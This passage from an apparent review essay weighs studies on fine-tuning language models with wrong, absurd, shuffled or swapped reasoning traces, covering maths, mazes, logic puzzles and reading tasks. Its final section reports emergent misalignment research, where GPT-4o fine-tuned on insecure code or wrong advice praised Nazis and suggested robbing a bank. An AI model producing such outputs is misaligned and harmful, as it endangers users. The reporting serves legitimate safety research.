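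The subject of the traces hardly mattered either. Traces about science questions raised the same student's average score in mathematics to 44.6% when they ended in correct answers and 43.7% when they ended in wrong ones, as much as mathematical traces did. In another experiment, two larger Qwen students trained on correct solutions to problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. They improved about as much as students trained on randomly chosen problems.

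Some of the gain probably came from learning the format, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, Qwen3-4B scored 16.2% before training on the traces, below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 29.6% after training on traces that ended in right answers and 31.5% after training on traces that ended in wrong ones, both not far above guessing.

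A much smaller experiment suggests the same. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) compares 50 solutions that reached correct answers with 50 that reached wrong answers but stated them in the right format. The two sets brought out a base model's reasoning to a similar extent. Fifty solutions can hardly teach much mathematics, so most of it must have come from the base model.

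Yu and colleagues explain their results with what they call the behavioural hypothesis, that long traces mainly teach a model to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work. The evidence for this is good for these students. But if the hypothesis is right, a developer can conclude less from the 97.7% figure when their student has to learn something new.

### Back to the training problems

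Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on wrong solutions to a set of problems and then tested it on the same problems. It got 34.6% right, up from 13.1% before the training. They conclude that the model had not simply memorised the wrong answers.

That is true, but the other student's results weaken the point. That student was trained on right answers to these problems for three passes over the data, and it still solved only 36.4% of them, fewer than the 46% its teacher solved. It evidently hadn't memorised the right answers, so there was little reason to expect the first student to memorise wrong ones.

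A more telling check would count how many of the student's remaining wrong answers match the teacher's. Yu and colleagues don't report this, so their students could have improved at mathematics overall and still picked up some of the teacher's systematic errors.

### Human solutions and the Countdown puzzle

Chandra and colleagues added human-written solutions to the comparison. Their main teacher, Gemma 2 27B, attempted each problem up to 64 times. For each problem that yielded both, they kept one trace with a right final answer and one with a wrong final answer. They tested the students on MATH500 (500 competition problems), GSM8K, MBPP (short programming tasks), and Countdown (a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target). The percentages below are each student's best score at any point in training.

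| Test | Student | Untrained, with four examples | Human solutions | Right-ending traces | Wrong-ending traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma 2 2B | 17 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MATH500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B | 25 | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| MBPP | Gemma 2 2B | – | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| MBPP | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 40 | 49 | 43 |
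| Countdown | Gemma 2 2B | 6 | – | 36 | 16 |
| Countdown | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | – | 38 | 21 |

On the first three tests, these students learned more from a model's failed attempts than from people's correct solutions. It is less clear which of the two model-written sets was better. Llama's best score on MATH500 was one point higher with the wrong-ending traces than with the other set, but its average over the whole training run was three points lower (15% versus 18%).

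Chandra and colleagues think the human solutions did badly because their style is far from the student's own. To test this, they had Gemma 2 27B paraphrase those solutions, which were correct, without changing the content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised the 2B student's MATH500 score from 17% to 20%. It raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma student's score from 30% to 37%, higher than that student scored after training on traces that ended in right answers (34%) or wrong answers (32%).

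Style may explain only part of the improvement. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems too little to account for seven points. In the example the paper prints, the paraphrase also ends with the exact answer line the prompt specifies, while the human original doesn't. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the answer format.

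Countdown is the exception in the table. Training on traces that ended in right answers added 22 to 30 points over the untrained models given four examples, while training on wrong-answer traces added only 5 to 10. A third student, Qwen2.5 1.5B, went from 9% to 34% with right-answer traces and to 18% with wrong-answer ones.

An example from the paper suggests why. The puzzle is to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. A correct trace finds 86 − 50 = 36, then 36 + 63 = 99, then 99 − 42 = 57. A wrong one identifies 63 − 6 as a way to reach 57, but never makes a 6 and ends with an expression worth 31. The arithmetic in this game is easy, but finding a combination that reaches the target is hard. Chandra and colleagues kept only wrong traces whose final expression followed the rules, so a student could learn the rules and the layout from them, but they contained no successful searches.

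### How much bad reasoning a student can take

Traces that end in wrong answers usually mix good and bad steps. To see what happens without the good steps, Chandra and colleagues took Gemma's traces that end in correct answers and replaced a growing share of them with deliberately absurd ones, like the lemonade solution with the square root of 24. They trained Gemma 2 2B on the resulting data and tested it on MATH500.

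| Share of absurd traces | Best score |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The paper compares these scores with the 17% that the student reached after training on human solutions. The untrained model, which scored 12% without examples and 17% with four, is a better baseline for judging whether the training helped. When 75% of the traces were absurd, the student did no better than the untrained model did without examples, and when all of them were absurd, it did worse.

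This rules out format and familiar style as complete explanations of why wrong-ending traces work. The absurd traces lacked sound reasoning, but they came from the same teacher in the same format and were about as predictable to the student as the right-ending traces. At the start of training, the student's loss was 0.59 on the absurd traces, 0.57 on the right-ending ones, and 0.86 on the human solutions.

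Ordinary traces with wrong answers gave 19%, so by this measure they did about as much harm as making a little under a quarter of the training set absurd. The traces that Chandra and colleagues read by hand are consistent with this, since Gemma's traces with right answers had wrong reasoning as often as its traces with wrong answers were wrong throughout. But the sample is too small to show how large the difference in quality was.

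### Half-wrong training sets that cost twelve points

In other experiments, wrong conclusions lowered performance substantially. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on solutions to GSM8K problems and tested it on GSM8K and five altered or harder versions of it. The overall score was 42.0 when all the training solutions ended in correct answers, and 29.2 when half ended in wrong ones. With a set of very short solutions, the same change lowered the score from 32.6 to 20.6.

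Prasad and colleagues mainly study intrinsic dimensionality, the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a student can reach a fixed accuracy on its training problems. A low number suggests that the demonstrations share a simple pattern. Mixing in wrong solutions raised the number from about 2 million to 257 million for the ordinary solutions, and from about 4 million to 2.7 billion for the short ones. The researchers infer that wrong solutions contradict the right ones and leave the student without a consistent rule to learn.

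Some of that increase may come from how it was measured. The student had to reach 63% accuracy. If the team scored it against the answers in its demonstrations, a student that always gave the true answer would match only half of them, and would have to memorise some wrong answers to reach 63%. The twelve-point drop on the tests doesn't have this problem.

The paper doesn't explain where the wrong solutions came from, which matters a good deal. Its teacher, Gemma 3 27B, rarely fails on GSM8K. For most styles of solution, at least 7,000 of the roughly 7,500 problems remained after the team filtered out wrong answers. To fill half of a training set with genuine mistakes, the team would have needed many attempts at a small number of hard problems. If they instead asked the teacher for wrong solutions, the results would be more like Chandra and colleagues' absurd traces. In that study, making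 half the training set absurd lowered the score by nine points, a loss of a similar size.

### A student that lost what it knew

The most damaging traces with wrong answers come from *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, a paper on social bias by Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025). They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answer reading-comprehension questions and trained Llama 3.1 8B on its traces, a method they call ReGiFT ("reasoning-guided fine-tuning"). They then tested the trained Llama model on BBQ, a set of questions about people of different ages, religions and nationalities. Some BBQ passages contain the answer. When a passage doesn't, the correct response is to decline to answer rather than fall back on a stereotype. The results for age are below, in percent.

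| Training set | Passage lacks the answer | Passage contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 77.8 |
| Right-ending traces | 70.0 | 89.1 |
| All traces | 54.4 | 72.9 |
| Wrong-ending traces | 15.5 | 16.3 |

The set of all traces included every right-ending one, so adding the wrong-ending traces lowered the student's score by 16 points. A student trained only on wrong-ending traces scored 16% on questions whose answers were in the text it was given, down from 78% before training. Results for religion and nationality followed the same pattern.

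The student scored between 11% and 16% on all six combinations of topic and passage. Kabra and colleagues conclude that flawed reasoning actively introduces bias, but a biased student should do worst when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The uniformly low scores would be better explained if many of the rejected traces had no readable answer and the student learned to write the same way.

Alternatively, the student may have learned the rule backwards. The reading questions came from SQuAD 2.0, which mixes questions that the passage answers with questions that it doesn't. A teacher can fail on the first kind by declining to answer and on the second by answering anyway, and a student trained only on such failures would learn to do the same. Sorting the rejected traces by type of failure would show whether either explanation is right.

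### Why the results disagree

Much seems to depend on whether the correct part of a wrong trace contains what the student needs to learn. In a long solution to a mathematics problem, the method and most of the working can be correct despite a slip. Yu and colleagues say that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct, and they apply their conclusion mainly to local faults. The failed programs in the MBPP experiment also ran, and a program could count as failed for missing a single test. In Countdown, the wrong traces lacked a successful search, which was the skill being taught. In reading comprehension, almost all the student has to learn is which words to pick out, or whether to pick any, and a wrong answer gets that wrong.

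The student's existing skill also affects the result, but doesn't determine it alone. Training mostly drew out skill that Yu and colleagues' students already had, and wrong traces did this about as well as right ones. In Countdown, the untrained students scored zero without examples, and right answers made a large difference. Qwen2.5 1.5B started at 53% on MATH500 and gained nothing from Gemma's traces, right or wrong. But Kabra and colleagues' student could answer most of the clear questions before training and lost that ability, so existing skill doesn't protect against a sufficiently bad training set.

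Wrong-ending traces also tend to come from harder problems, because a problem that the teacher always solves contributes none. Harder problems might teach more and so hide some of the damage from wrong endings. This could well have happened in Chandra and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, where the wrong-ending set did slightly better than the right-ending set. The teacher produced wrong-ending traces for only 594 of the 7,473 problems, while the right-ending traces came from a random selection. This explanation is less likely for Yu and colleagues' result, because their students learned as much from easy problems as from random ones.

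Length doesn't explain the pattern either. Qwen3-4B wrote answers of almost the same average length after both kinds of training (1,497 and 1,495 tokens). In the fairness experiment, the wrong-ending traces were much longer, averaging 244 tokens against 140, and training on them gave the worst results.

Wrong-ending traces from a stronger teacher can be better to learn from, but not always. Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on its own traces and, separately, on the 27B model's. On MATH500, the student scored 19% after training on its own right-ending traces and 15% after training on its own wrong-ending ones. With the larger model's traces, it scored 23% and 19%. The stronger teacher thus raised the score by four points in both cases, and wrong-ending traces gave a score four points below right-ending ones with either teacher. Yuan and colleagues found that unfiltered traces from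 a still weaker teacher, with half a billion parameters, lowered a student's score. But the teacher in the fairness experiment was four times the size of its student and trained for reasoning, and training on its failed traces severely harmed the student.

The same figures are evidence against the idea that closeness to the student's own style is what matters most. Gemma 2 2B learned more from the 27B model's writing than from its own, which is as close to its style as text can be. A familiar style doesn't make up for absurd content, but closeness does seem to help among correct solutions. Prasad and colleagues compared 14 ways of writing out answers to the same problems and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between how predictable the text was to the student and how well the student did after training on it.

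The last possible explanation is error in the answer-checker. A checker may reject a right answer because it's written in an unexpected form or because the answer key is wrong, which puts a correct trace in the wrong-ending set. How much this matters depends on how often the teacher is right. If a teacher is right 95% of the time and the checker rejects 2% of its right answers, more than a quarter of the "wrong" traces are correct. This could make wrong-ending traces look more useful than they are on GSM8K, where strong teachers seldom fail.

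Right answers wrongly marked as wrong can't explain much of Yu and colleagues' result. Their checker accepted 46% of the teacher's answers. If it wrongly rejected 2% of the right ones, correct traces would make up less than 2% of the wrong-ending set, and if it rejected 10%, they would still make up less than 10%. Such mistakes should be rare in Countdown, where a program can calculate the value of any expression, and training on wrong-ending traces worked poorly there. Kabra and colleagues checked whether an answer contained the expected wording, which can reject a right answer that leaves out a word or uses a different one. Their wrong-ending set may therefore have contained some right answers, which would make the student's collapse more puzzling.

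### What filtering by final answer gains and loses

A developer usually has traces with right answers and traces with wrong ones, and has to decide whether to discard the wrong ones. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, report better results from keeping them. Their method teaches a reasoning model to write less by training it on shortened versions of its own traces. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, two mathematics competitions. Training on only the 421 with right answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%.

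This is weak evidence. Each competition has 30 problems, so the scores amount to 15 problems against 13 in one and 16 against 10 in the other. In the paper's main evaluation, with 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same 1,000-trace model scored only 32.7% on HMMT, slightly below the filtered model. The unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, and its traces varied much more in length.

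According to the paper's formula, every training example ends with the known correct answer. If the team applied this to the 579 failed traces too, those traces no longer ended in wrong answers. Before this training, the model had scored 73.3% on AIME, so both versions of the training made it less accurate there.

*Stepwise-Querying* (2026), a newer paper on learning from teachers that keep their reasoning hidden, reports a similar result to *Hint Tuning*. Students trained on unfiltered data did better than students trained only on traces with right answers. But in Yuan and colleagues' experiments with small Qwen teachers, filtering raised the student's score by one to five points in all three main pairings, even though it left less data. In the fairness experiment, filtering raised the score by far more.

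The most obvious drawback of filtering is that it discards data. Yu and colleagues' checker rejected 54% of their generated traces. To test whether the rejected traces were useful, they first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 512 traces with correct answers, and it scored 20.4%. Adding five traces with wrong answers for each correct one raised the score to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew towards 5,120.

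The larger set was six times the size of the smaller, so the experiment shows that wrong-ending traces are better than nothing. It doesn't show that they are as good as additional right-ending traces. A developer can often get more right-ending traces by asking the teacher again, since a teacher that succeeds 46% of the time needs about two attempts per success. Wrong-ending traces are most useful on problems that the teacher never solves, however many times it tries.

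Filtering therefore removes the hardest problems from the training set. This may not matter much in Yu and colleagues' set-up. With the total number of traces held roughly constant, students trained on 500 problems did about as well as students trained on 16,000. That result probably wouldn't hold for a skill that appears only in the hard problems.

Filtering also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. More seriously, it depends on the answer key. Suppose a teacher model answers the question about school courses with 9 in 70% of its attempts and with 12 in 20%, and the overseer believes that the answer is 12. A student trained on all the attempts would learn that 9 is the most likely answer, but filtering would leave only the traces that end in 12.

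## Experiments with deliberately corrupted traces

A teacher's failed attempts differ from its successes in several ways, so even when a student learns equally well from both, it's hard to tell which features it learned from. Experimenters can isolate the effect of one feature by altering it alone in correct traces. The problems, the teacher and the rest of the text stay the same, so any change in the student should come from the alteration. Chandra and colleagues' increasingly absurd training sets were a step in this direction, but an absurd solution is wrong in every respect.

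Researchers explain the benefits of training on flawed traces in three ways. The student may learn procedures that carry over to new problems, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result. It may learn only form and length, writing many steps in the expected style and ending with a readable answer. Or the training may bring out an ability the student already had but seldom used. Altering the traces can help distinguish these explanations. For example, a student that learns only form should do just as well when the steps in its demonstrations are in the wrong order.

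### Digits, keywords and the order of steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, altered 4,618 correct mathematics traces in sixteen ways. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model that reasons at length, tries alternatives and checks its work. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, averaged 54.2% on four mathematics tests before training and 66.3% after training on the unaltered traces. (The paper prints 56.7% for the untrained student, but its four scores average 54.2%.) The table gives the student's average after training on each type of altered trace, and the share of the trace affected.

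| Alteration | Light | Heavy | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits in place of the real ones | 64.5 (20%) | 62.0 (70%) | 2.7 |
| No keywords such as "wait" or "alternatively" | 62.3 (20%) | 65.9 (50%) | 63.0 |
| Steps in random order | 62.3 (33%) | 57.2 (67%) | 56.1 |
| Steps missing | 62.3 (33%) | 53.5 (67%) | 49.5 |
| Steps from other problems in place of the real ones | 63.7 (33%) | 52.0 (67%) | 44.5 |

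Differences of two or three points mean little here. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the average by 0.8 points. The student also scored higher with half of the keywords removed than with a fifth removed, which is very unlikely to be a real effect.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the student on an equal number of traces in which the teacher itself had reached a wrong answer. The student scored 63.1%, keeping about three quarters of the gain. Three AIME problems account for most of the shortfall.

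Changing content caused by far the largest loss in the table, although the paper concludes that the structure of a trace is critical and the content of individual steps has minimal impact. When every digit was random but the order of the steps and the writing style were intact, the student's score fell to 2.7%.

The theory of random errors explains the digit results better. If a replacement digit is equally likely to be any of the ten, then replacing 70% of the digits leaves the right one in place 37% of the time, while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. Havrilla and Iyer's arithmetic students also tolerated 70% digit noise. When all the digits are replaced, each of the ten appears 10% of the time, so averaging can't recover the right one. The student in this experiment could also calculate already, so it hardly needed the digits to learn arithmetic. None of the sixteen alterations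 repeated the same wrong step across traces, so the experiment can't show that systematic content errors are harmless.

The importance of step order also fits the theory. A wrong digit spoils a few next-token predictions at random, but in a shuffled trace most steps no longer follow from the ones before them, and no right continuation appears more often than the rest. Inserting steps from other problems is worse still, because a step about counting, though sound by itself, may appear in the middle of a geometry solution. Student models trained on such traces would refer to earlier steps that didn't exist or introduce a second case without a first.

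These students still wrote long answers in the style of reasoning. On MATH500, the student trained on fully shuffled traces averaged 5,613 tokens per answer, compared with 3,551 for the student trained on unaltered traces, and used the checking keywords more than twice as often. However, it scored only 82%, while the other student scored 89%. More than 92% of its responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

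Deleting every step had the opposite effect on length. Li and colleagues kept the finished solution at the end of each trace, so the training data still included a correct explanation of every problem, but not the trying and checking that leads up to it. Students trained on these traces learned to answer in about 500 tokens and did worse than the untrained model.

### Searches through the wrong maze

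Nobody can check a long trace written in ordinary language with complete certainty. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mazes, where a program can check every step. Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid with walls, and the student has to write a path from the start to the goal.

The traces record runs of A\*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of cells it could visit next and scores each one by adding the number of steps taken from the start to the horizontal and vertical distance left to the goal. It always continues from the cell with the lowest score. Whenever it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, it prints the cell's coordinates, step count and remaining distance. A checker can replay this record and stop at the first illegal move, such as a step into a wall.

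The students had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. Each trained on 500,000 mazes, and every training example ended with the correct path for its maze. Some students' examples contained only the path, some had a correct trace before it, and some had a "swapped" trace from a different maze before it. The table shows the percentage of new mazes that each student solved. The caves come from a random walk through solid wall, and no student trained on them.

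| Training mazes | Traces | New mazes of the same type | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Corridors without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Randomly scattered walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Randomly scattered walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The search through the wrong maze was at least as useful for training as the search through the right one. For mazes with scattered walls, the wrong search still gave better results when the team repeated the training with different starting weights (87% against 65%).

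However, a swapped trace is still a true record of some maze. It shows which cells are neighbours and how the distances change from one cell to the next, so it teaches the geometry of the grid. The student without traces saw just as many mazes but far less text. Writing a long trace also gives a model more computation before it outputs a path, whatever the trace contains. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

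Correct traces may have done worse because a student that actually searches can get lost in an unfamiliar maze, while one that reproduces a typical search will finish in the usual way. Across all five types of test maze, about a third of the outputs from students trained on correct traces contained malformed steps, compared with 10% or less for the other students. Valmeekam and colleagues also report that many searches reached the 32,000-token limit without finding a solution.

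Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone. With a smaller set of 50,000 corridor mazes, accuracy fell to between 60% and 65% when a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces were swapped, but recovered when all of them were. The paper infers that consistency matters more than correctness. A mixed set gives the student model no signal for whether the trace it is writing should describe the maze it was given.

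The results are different for a pretrained student, which is the usual case in practice. In an appendix, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 corridor mazes, with the traces written in English. Every version of the student solved at least 98% of new mazes of the same type, but the versions differed on other types of maze.

| Traces | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 61.5 |
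| Correct | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The paper calls these results largely consistent with the main ones. But here the swapped traces were no better than having no traces, and they made performance on caves considerably worse. Correct traces were by far the best on the long corridors.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, students trained on swapped traces also did far worse on the longer word problems than those trained on clean ones, but moderately damaged traces still helped. With 30% of the sentences out of order, the student solved 75% of problems that took 15 operations, compared with 25% without any trace.

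### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, similarly altered traces for questions about short texts. In one example, the text lists a man's employers with dates, and the question is where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace names the type of question (one job falls within the period of another) and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace names the wrong type and quotes the wrong fact, but both traces end in the right answer, the museum.

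The team used three question sets: CoTemp (overlapping dates, as above), MARCO (real search queries with web passages) and bAbI (simple stories that test deduction).

| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
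| MARCO | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

The student did better with incorrect traces than with correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, and worse in the other four. In five of the seven, it did better with no traces than with correct ones. Since correct traces didn't help in those five, comparing them with incorrect ones can't show which part of a trace the student learns from. Only Qwen on MARCO gained much from traces, and it scored six points higher with correct ones than with incorrect ones.

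Bhambri and colleagues also found that valid traces and right answers only loosely go together in the students' output. On bAbI, 72% of the test questions got a faulty trace and a right answer, and 23% got a valid trace and a right answer. Some of this may reflect strict marking, because a typical bAbI question needs about three facts, and a trace that leaves one out presumably counts as faulty. They also found no statistically significant link between valid traces and right answers, but they ran this test on students trained only on demonstrations that paired a wrong trace with a right answer, so a link would have been surprising.

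Even maze students trained only on correct traces sometimes found the right path after an invalid search. In one test with corridor mazes, 88% of the right paths followed a valid search when the mazes were as hard as those in training, compared with 52% on the hardest mazes. Accuracy fell from 68% to 16% between the two. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that a student has learned the procedure in its demonstrations.

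In the studies of mazes and short texts, every demonstration has a correct conclusion and only the reasoning is wrong, whereas a trace with a wrong conclusion often contains much good reasoning. A correct conclusion trains the student towards the right answer even when the reasoning is irrelevant, while a wrong one would train it away from that answer. With correct conclusions, the student can also learn to go directly from the question to the answer and produce the trace without using it.

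So these studies show that a student can tolerate irrelevant reasoning, but they give no reason to think that wrong conclusions are harmless. If anything, they suggest that wrong conclusions are harmful, since a student that ignores the trace can learn only from the conclusion.

### Wrong answers to logic puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained students on wrong conclusions with no reasoning traces. They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, while Jacob says that they are the same kind. The solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. A student solves a puzzle only if it identifies every person correctly.

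Llama 3 8B improved on new puzzles even though every answer in its training set was wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from the parts of those answers that were still correct. To make each wrong answer, they picked a random number of people, from one up to everyone in the puzzle, and switched their identities. In a puzzle with five people, this switches three identities on average, so 40% of the identities in the training set were correct.

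Averaging can't be the whole explanation. An identity has only two possible values, so a label that is right 40% of the time gives the opposite identity 60% of the time, and averaging should teach the student to call knights knaves. The most common wrong answer is the exact opposite of the truth and makes up a fifth of the training set.

The wrong answers are more accurate about pairs of people. They correctly show whether any two of the five are of the same kind 60% of the time, because switching both labels leaves the pair's relation unchanged. A student could therefore learn to sort the islanders into two groups and need only a hint about which group is lying. This would fit the paper's finding that the gains were clearest when the test prompt included a correctly solved puzzle or asked for step-by-step reasoning. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the student may also have learned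 simply to state an identity for everyone.

GPT-4o-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, behaved more as the theory predicts. Training on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers didn't help it, and it got worse at easier puzzles with two, three or four people. It improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong. In a set with half wrong answers, 70% of the individual identities are right, so averaging over the examples helps the student.

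Xie and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini correct answers with corrupted traces. One version replaced a single step with one from another puzzle, with the names changed to fit, and the other shuffled all the steps. The model improved with both, but more slowly and less than with clean traces, and shuffling did more harm than the one wrong step. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results for a different model and a different kind of problem.

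### Ten examples

If much of the benefit comes from form, a handful of examples should be enough. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for twenty epochs on ten worked solutions for each of five mathematics tests.

| Ten examples with | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with incorrect answers | 62.6 |
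| Steps in random order | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the final answer | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

Ten correct solutions per test raised the score by 26 points, and solutions with incorrect answers raised it almost as much. More data added little in a related run, where the average over four tests rose from 62.4% with two examples per subset to 65.3% with ten, and was no higher with 2,500. These results are the best evidence that a large part of such gains doesn't come from learning new reasoning.

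The title overstates the finding by saying that the students only imitate a format. Yang and colleagues define format as the step-by-step solution procedure itself, which covers much of what other researchers would call reasoning. Damaging the order or the text of the steps lowered scores by 11 to 17 points, even though the traces still looked broadly like worked solutions. When ten bare answers taught this student to skip the steps, it lost most of its ability and its score dropped to 8.3%, which shows how much it depends on writing them out.

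The benefit also depended on the student model. Ten correct solutions roughly doubled the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 24% to 47%, on a slightly larger set of tests. DeepSeek-Math-7B rose only from 9.9% to 10.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 3.7% to 3.9%. If the examples taught only a layout, these weaker students should have learned it too. Either they didn't, or they did but had too little mathematical ability to benefit much from it.

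### Procedure, form or existing ability

The results from shuffled traces are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that students learn only form and length. After training on shuffled traces, Li and colleagues' student produced more text and more signs of reflection than after training on clean ones, but it lost most of the gain that clean traces had given. After training on traces with steps from other problems, it performed worse than before training, as did Chandra and colleagues' student after training on absurd solutions.

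A follow-up to the study of short texts gives weaker evidence against form as the explanation. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared the rule-based traces about employers and dates with traces by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at great length, and with summaries and explanations of R1's traces. The R1 traces produced the best results in three of four students. The incorrect rule-based traces were among the worst for all four, despite their perfectly regular form. But the correct rule-based traces were also among the worst, so the result isn't evidence that incorrectness caused the poor performance. The rule-based traces were also very short, so length is another possible explanation.

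People's ratings of the traces did not predict how useful the traces were for training. A hundred participants rated the correct rule-based traces as the easiest to follow and R1's as the hardest.

The swapped mazes are the strongest evidence against the idea that students learn a transferable procedure. Training on traces that searched a different maze raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, even though such a trace can't show how to search the maze it is paired with. The ten examples are also evidence against the idea, because they are too few to teach the methods needed for five different tests. However, correct traces worked clearly better when Qwen3-8B was tested on long corridors and when students had to solve longer word problems than those in training. Students seem to need the real procedure mostly when a new problem goes beyond what they were trained on.

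The idea that training releases existing ability can't explain the results of the maze students that started from random weights, since they had no ability to release. Nor does it easily explain the logic puzzle results. Before training, GPT-4o-mini solved about 1% of puzzles with eight people, where a random guess is right one time in 256. Taking a vote among 40 attempts raised this only to 2%. After training on 10,000 such puzzles with correct answers and no traces, it solved 52%.

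For mathematics in pretrained students, though, the evidence fits well with the idea that training releases an ability the student already has. Li and colleagues let students that had not been trained on the traces attempt each problem of one test several times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With between 2 and 16 attempts, these students matched their own single-attempt score after training on 17,000 traces. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, improved only slightly after the training.

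Release and procedure may be partly compatible. The untrained students needed an answer key to pick out the right attempt, while the trained ones had to reach the right answer without one. A habit of checking results and abandoning dead ends would help with that. Shuffled steps no longer demonstrate this habit, but a trace with a wrong conclusion can demonstrate it well if its checking is sound.

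## When training on wrong answers changes the model more broadly

Nearly all the student models so far were tested on tasks that resembled their training data. But wrong demonstrations could also change how a model responds to unrelated requests, such as questions about how to make money or what it would do with power.

The theory of random errors doesn't rule out broader changes to the model. Even when no particular wrong answer is worth learning, a student may learn that the answers are wrong, because that can be highly predictable.

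### Inferring the author

Pretraining text includes careful textbooks, careless homework, satire and fraud. Inferring what sort of author wrote the start of a document helps a model predict the rest, and we can think of fine-tuning as making the same kind of inference about who wrote the demonstrations.

As an illustration, suppose that a careful author makes mistakes in 10% of demonstrations and a careless one in 90%, and that before training the odds of a careless author are 2 to 98. A wrong demonstration is nine times as likely to come from the careless author, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies those odds by nine. After three wrong demonstrations the odds are

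$$\frac{2}{98}\times 9^3=\frac{1458}{98}$$

which is a probability of about 94%. (It is 16% after one wrong demonstration and 62% after two.) The three mistakes don't have to resemble each other. A right demonstration divides the odds by nine, so it cancels out one wrong one.

If all the demonstrations are about counting problems, they don't show how the author would answer a history question. Suppose three quarters of careless authors are careless about everything and the rest only about counting. Both kinds fit the demonstrations equally well, so the ratio stays at three to one however many wrong counting answers the student sees. A single right answer about history would change it to one to three. How far the errors spread to other subjects depends on the student's prior expectations and on what else is in the training set.

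This is only an analogy, because gradient training doesn't keep a list of authors or multiply odds. A second pass over the same three demonstrations changes the student further, although it adds no evidence about who wrote them. The learning rate also affects how much the student changes.

The analogy is closer when the wrong answers are in a prompt, because the model's parameters don't change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt made 2% to 17% of answers misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Examples of insecure code had no such effect.

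### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that praised Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the results were interesting, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

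Insecure code may still do what the user asked, so it isn't quite a wrong answer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary wrong answers. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one subject, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. All the sets of wrong answers caused similar, significant misalignment, more than insecure code did, and the correct answers caused none. One copy trained on bad advice about cars began a list of quick ways to make money with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

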